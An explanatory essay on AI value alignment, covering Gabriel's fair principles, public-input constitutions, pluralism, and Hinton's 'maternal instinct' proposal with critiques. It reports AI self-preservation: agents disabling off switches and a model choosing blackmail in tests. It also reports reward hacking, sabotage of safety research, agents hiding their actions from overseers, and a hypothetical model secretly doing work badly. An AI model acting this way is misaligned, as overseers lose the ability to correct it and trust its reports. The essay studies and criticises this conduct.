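Like Hinton, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from the fact that people disagree about values, but he doesn't conclude that value alignment is hopeless. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he separates the technical question of how to put values into AI from the normative question of which values to put in. *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023) also uses this distinction. On the normative question, Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different moralities could accept as fair, instead of looking for the one true morality.

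He considers several ways to find them. One is to look for overlap between moral traditions, for example on human rights. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know what place in society they would occupy. If 60 raters slightly prefer answer A to answer B and 40 find A insulting, RLHF would favor A. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 100 would probably choose B, giving up a small likely benefit to avoid the risk of a serious insult.

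People also disagree about fairness, including whether a fair procedure should count future generations or animals. Kulveit and Hadshar similarly object to appealing to people's preferences about their own preferences, which they say just moves the conflict up a level. But people who disagree about outcomes often disagree less about procedures. For example, the losing side in an election usually accepts the result even though it hates the winner's policies. Gabriel's approach requires only that much agreement, but among people who have never shared a government.

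*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* describes an older proposal, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wish we were. The AI would then act on whatever those predicted wants had in common.

The answer depends on whether people's values would have much in common after more reflection. Carlsmith calls the idea that they would a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track across a city and then split towards opposite ends of the map. The theories agree about stealing from the poor because everyone tested them on cases like that. But they can split widely in other cases. Carlsmith gives the example of two kinds of utilitarian who both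 want to reduce suffering. With unlimited power, one would fill the universe with bliss and the other would prefer it empty. More reflection might bring people together, but it might also move them further apart.

### Public input and pluralism

Developers can also ask people. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues (2024) did so in *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for an AI and voted on each other's proposals. The team turned the statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a model on them. Only about half of their ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written. The model did as well as a comparable one on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias.

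The participants agreed on most statements, which counts against Hinton's view. But the team left out statements that lacked support across the main groups of opinion, so the result reflects only the views people share. The survey also covered only one country, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. Such surveys give operators better information about the public, but operators can still ignore it.

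Another approach is to stop looking for one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model could lay out the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular viewpoint on request, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. Laying out the range works well for a question about the ethics of abortion. Adopting viewpoints on request works for an adviser to a religious community, but it lets the user choose the values, so it has the same drawbacks as intent alignment.

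Pluralism works best when people can each have their own answer. An AI that runs a city's power grid has to decide which district loses electricity in a shortage, and it can't give 60% of the residents one decision and 40% another. As AI is used more for taking actions and less for conversation, more of its choices will probably have to be the same for everyone.

### Survival first

Some people refuse to argue about whose values AI should follow until they know humanity will survive AI. Carlsmith takes this seriously. He compares the situation to *Game of Thrones*, where rival houses have to stop fighting over the throne because an army of the dead is marching on all of them. Asking "aligned with whom?" too early could encourage a race to control the technology, and the answer won't matter if everyone is dead. He still thinks the question is worth asking, partly because people have much more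 experience of conflict with each other than with AI.

Almost everyone values human survival, but a few people reject it. Hinton worries that a small cult, or one person with a grudge, could use AI to design a deadly virus. A rule that AI must never help kill everyone would override these people's values, and hardly anyone would call that unfair.

The rule would also leave almost everything else open. For example, humanity could survive under a permanent dictatorship. Developers can't fill the gap by adding whatever else most people want, either. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. They also say that anyone trying to solve alignment must deal carefully with evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped at least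 some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. A plausible example is the preference for one's own group over outsiders, which is very widely shared.

People who all want to survive can still weigh survival differently against other things. Suppose a government could gain a decisive lead over its rivals by taking a 1% risk of human extinction. It would keep the whole advantage, while everyone on Earth would share the risk. It might well take the risk, and so might its rivals, though none of them wants humanity to die out.

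## Does anyone know how to make AI care about people?

Even a rule that hardly anyone disputes, such as that AI must never help kill everyone, protects people only if developers can build an AI that keeps it. Hinton says that they can't yet. His argument, pieced together from talks and interviews in 2025 and 2026, goes like this:

1. Being intelligent and wanting what people want are different things.
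2. An AI agent with almost any goal will adopt subgoals such as staying switched on and getting more control.
3. People can't restrain something much more intelligent than they are.
4. So people will be safe only if the AI doesn't want to harm or replace them.
5. Nobody knows how to ensure that.

Few researchers deny that an intelligent system can lack good will. Yann LeCun disputes Hinton's claims about subgoals and human control, and researchers who think alignment has become tractable dispute his conclusion.

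### Subgoals and control

An agent is an AI that acts in the world, for example by buying things online, instead of only answering questions. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao (2025) gives Hinton's explanation of why agents need subgoals. Someone who wants to get to America, for instance, first has to get to an airport. An agent isn't much use unless it can make plans of this kind, but if it can, it will notice that it achieves nothing if somebody turns it off. More control also helps with nearly any task, and *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects smart agents to work that out "very quickly".

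A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* restates LeCun's objection that nothing suggests intelligence brings a desire for survival or dominance. People have such desires because they evolved, and machines didn't. But Hinton's argument doesn't require an inborn desire. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, and a 10% chance of being switched off first. Its overall chance of success is 81%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, so an agent that cares only about finishing will disable it, even if it doesn't fear death.

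Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In many simplified environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open, which usually means avoiding being shut down. The theorem is about perfect optimizers, which language models are not.

As evidence about real models, Hinton cites a test in which an AI blackmailed an engineer who was going to turn it off. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) ran tests like this in *Agentic Misalignment*, using an invented company and planted emails. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs. Hinton told Zhao that the AI did it "spontaneously", which slightly overstates the result, because the experimenters had deliberately closed off most of the model's other ways to protect itself. The result shows that a model can arrive at survival as a subgoal, but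 it is little evidence of how often one would in ordinary use.

Hinton thinks a kill switch won't help, because a much smarter AI could persuade the person guarding the switch not to use it. The AI might explain that if it were shut down, the electricity would fail and people would starve. He compared this to 6 January 2021, when Donald Trump got a crowd to invade the Capitol just by talking.

LeCun thinks people will stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient. In The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), Hinton calls this an extreme position, and says the same of Yudkowsky's certainty that AI will wipe people out. Still, LeCun's answer relies on the AI's goals rather than on anyone's ability to overpower it, so he and Hinton agree about where safety has to come from. They disagree about how hard it is to build in.

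The claim about restraint also applies only to AI *much* smarter than people. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, which suggests he thinks containment is worth trying for now.

### The mother and the baby

In June 2025 Hinton hoped that enough research would produce AI that never wants to harm people, but he didn't say what such an AI would be like. On 12 August, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers give AI maternal instincts, with AI as the mother and people as the babies. He argued that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He told Zhao that technology executives instead picture themselves as a starship captain who says "make it so" while a brilliant assistant does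 the work.

Hinton chose mothers because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a much more intelligent one. Several evolved traits make this possible. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she genuinely cares about it. She also wants the best for a disabled child who will never be as clever as she is. That matters because a superintelligence might have no use for people.

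"Controlling" is too strong a word, though, because a baby can get fed by crying but its mother decides nearly everything else. Maternal care is also less dependable than Hinton makes it sound. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, in *Mother Nature* (1999), gathered evidence from human history and other primates that a mother's commitment depends partly on her circumstances, and that some mothers abandon newborns when they lack food or help. This weakens the proposal's one working example but doesn't refute the proposal, since developers could aim for something more reliable than evolution produced.

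Hinton expects rival states to share methods for making AI not want control, because none of them wants AI to take over. He suggested to Zhao that each country set up an institute with access to the country's smartest AI. The institutes would test these methods and tell each other what worked, without revealing how the AI itself works. He would start with European countries, Singapore, South Korea and perhaps China, with the United States joining later.

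This plan depends on making AI benevolent being "more or less independent" of making it smarter, as Hinton says it is. He may be right about some techniques, such as his example of removing the diaries of serial killers from training data, which a country could describe without revealing much. A technique that depends on the details of one model would be harder to share safely and might not work on another country's model.

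### Would the care last?

A superintelligence could presumably rewrite its own code, including whatever made it care about people. In late 2025 Hinton thought this wasn't a serious problem. He said that most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off because they know it would be bad for the baby, and that a caring AI would refuse for the same reason.

The argument works if the AI wants people to do well. An agent deciding whether to change its goals judges the change by its present goals, and by those the change usually looks bad. But the argument fails if the AI only wants to avoid signs of people's distress, because it could do that without helping them, just as a mother who only hated the sound of crying could use earplugs.

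It also covers only changes that the AI chooses. Further training can change a model's behaviour without the model choosing the change, as the experiments on emergent misalignment showed. And if the developers get care slightly wrong, the AI will resist having the mistake fixed. An AI that thinks caring means preventing every possible accident would resist correction as firmly as a mother would resist losing her instincts.

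Hinton sounded less sure by October 2026, when he spoke at Starmus, a science festival in the Canary Islands. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, opens with his comparison of AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owner, followed by the question of whether the solution is an AI mother instead of an obedient assistant. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which summarizes EFE, Hinton questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last if the AI could change its own code.

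That is nearly the opposite of what he had told Zhao. But EconoTimes summarizes in English a Spanish account of his remarks, and "questioned" could mean that he doubted it or only that he raised it as an open problem. He hadn't dropped the proposal. *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying at the same festival that people should make AI systems "so they really care about us" and that otherwise "we're toast". He also complained that almost nobody is working on the problem, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (Fabbretti, 2026).

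His earlier confidence had limits too. At Ai4 he said only that "most" AI mothers wouldn't want to lose the instinct, and he told Zhao that if one went rogue, the others might keep it under control. This works if the mothers fail separately. But if they are thousands of copies of one network, with the same connection strengths, they would all share the same flaw, and there may be no good mothers to control the rogue ones.

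### Objections and alternatives

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also spoke at Ai4, wants human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Boran (2026) discusses Li's alternative in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* and argues that people need governance and accountability, not a dated idea of motherhood. Li has a good point about agency, because a baby can be safe and still have no say in its own life. But if Hinton is right that people can't control something much smarter than they are, they may not be able to stay in charge once it exists. In that case, Li's view is a reason not to build it, or at least not soon.

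Hinton's own views create another difficulty. He believes that AI is already conscious and says that giving intelligent beings fewer rights than people is hypocritical. Yet he wants to design AI that cares more about people than about itself. A human mother, by contrast, has full rights and can have someone else look after her child.

LeCun replied to the proposal on LinkedIn. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes him calling it "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". In his "objective-driven" design, an AI would predict the results of its possible actions, then choose those that best achieve the objective people gave it without breaking built-in guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans. Many simpler ones would prevent things like running people over.

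This proposal is more specific than anything Hinton has offered, and it doesn't rely on a language model's learned behavior. But it still requires AI to submit to humans, which Hinton considers hopeless. The bigger problem is that nobody can write empathy in code the way they might write a speed limit. Some part of the system would have to learn to recognize harm to people, and a powerful planner would be good at finding plans that this part wrongly approves, a weakness that reward models already have.

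The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that computers lack the biology that makes care possible. Hormones may be essential if people want an AI that loves them. But for safety, it's enough that the AI reliably gives people's interests a lot of weight, and nobody has shown that this requires a body.

Hinton's proposal contains no technical specification. He said at Ai4 that researchers didn't know how to implement it technically (Shibu, 2025, *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'*). He also told Zhao that others had thought about the idea before him and that he hadn't read all the literature.

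*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a precise model of a machine that wants whatever a person wants but isn't sure what that is. Suppose the machine has a plan with a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the person decide, and the person always recognizes a bad plan, the average is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so the machine leaves the off switch alone because it cares about the person.

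Now suppose that the person judges plans correctly only a fraction $q$ of the time. Letting the person decide is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10q - 0.4 \times 10(1-q) = 10q - 4$$

This beats going ahead only if $q$ is above 0.6. A superintelligence may well think that people's judgment of its plans falls below that level, in which case it will overrule them for their own good. Hinton has made a similar point. Ma quotes him telling *The Atlantic* that even a very benevolent superintelligence will often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". The model also rests on the assumption that the machine wants what the person wants, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

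### Quarrelling children

Making AI care about people partly avoids the problem of conflicting values, which Hinton raised in the same interview with Zhao by comparing human values to perpendicular lines. A mother can want both her children to flourish without sharing their opinions, even if one is religious and the other is an atheist.

But a mother still has to choose when her children want the same toy. If two patients need the only available kidney, caring deeply about both doesn't determine who should get it. People also disagree about what is good for someone. A devout parent may think losing faith is the worst thing that could happen to a child. An AI that cares about the child has to take a view on that or leave the matter alone, which the parent would also count as a choice.

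Mothers also generally care much more about their own children than about other people's, and a government could use Hinton's methods to build an AI that feels this way about the country's own citizens. Two such AIs on opposite sides of a war could be more dangerous than obedient ones because neither would need orders. To avoid this, developers would have to specify that the AI should care about everyone, and how it should weigh one person's interests against another's. How to weigh those interests is still a question about values, though a smaller one than "whose values?"

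### Understanding people and caring about them

One argument that alignment has become tractable is that models now understand people well. Older discussions of AI risk often featured a machine that takes an order too literally. Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. Developers could therefore use a model's judgement to specify what they want, a task many earlier writers had expected to be very hard.

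Hinton concedes much of this in his carbon dioxide example, where the really smart AI understands what the order meant. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, as a con artist does with a victim. Rob Bensinger put this distinction in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives a small real example. OpenAI's o3 cheated on a programming task, and when METR asked whether it had followed the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

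A model has to understand what people want before it can care about them in any useful way, so understanding is still progress. Once a model has a good idea of what people want, it may need only a modest change to start acting on it. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that developers can read and adjust every connection in a network, while parents mostly raise decent people without anything like this access to a child's brain. Their comparison is a fair answer to Hinton's, but children are born with social instincts that evolved, and Hinton wants developers to work out how to build those instincts.

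There is also a plan that doesn't require solving the whole problem now. In *A Minimal Viable Product for Alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that people need only align an AI well enough for it to do alignment research and help align its successors. Hinton's question then becomes the more manageable one of whether today's models do that research honestly.

### Trusting AI with alignment research

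In one experiment, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tests and then also tried to sabotage safety research. Preventing such broad misbehaviour would help, but a well-meaning model could be a problem too.

Suppose researchers ask a model to help teach other models to evade monitors, so that they can find the monitors' weaknesses, and the model thinks the work is wrong. It could reasonably refuse openly, and the researchers could then explain themselves or find other help. If it instead secretly does the work badly, it has decent values but applies them dishonestly.

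The researchers might never notice. Real AI agents have already acted deceptively. Ma reports that in 2026, agents attacked outside systems and tried to hide what they had done from the people overseeing them.

The model that quietly does bad work would be acting like a parent, who often decides that a child's request is a bad idea and quietly fails to carry it out. Most people think this is fine with a three-year-old. It is a serious fault in a research assistant, because researchers who get poor results need to know whether the idea was bad or the assistant wasn't trying. Leike's plan depends on researchers being able to tell. An AI that cared about people in Hinton's sense would also need to be honest with them, including when it thought they were wrong.
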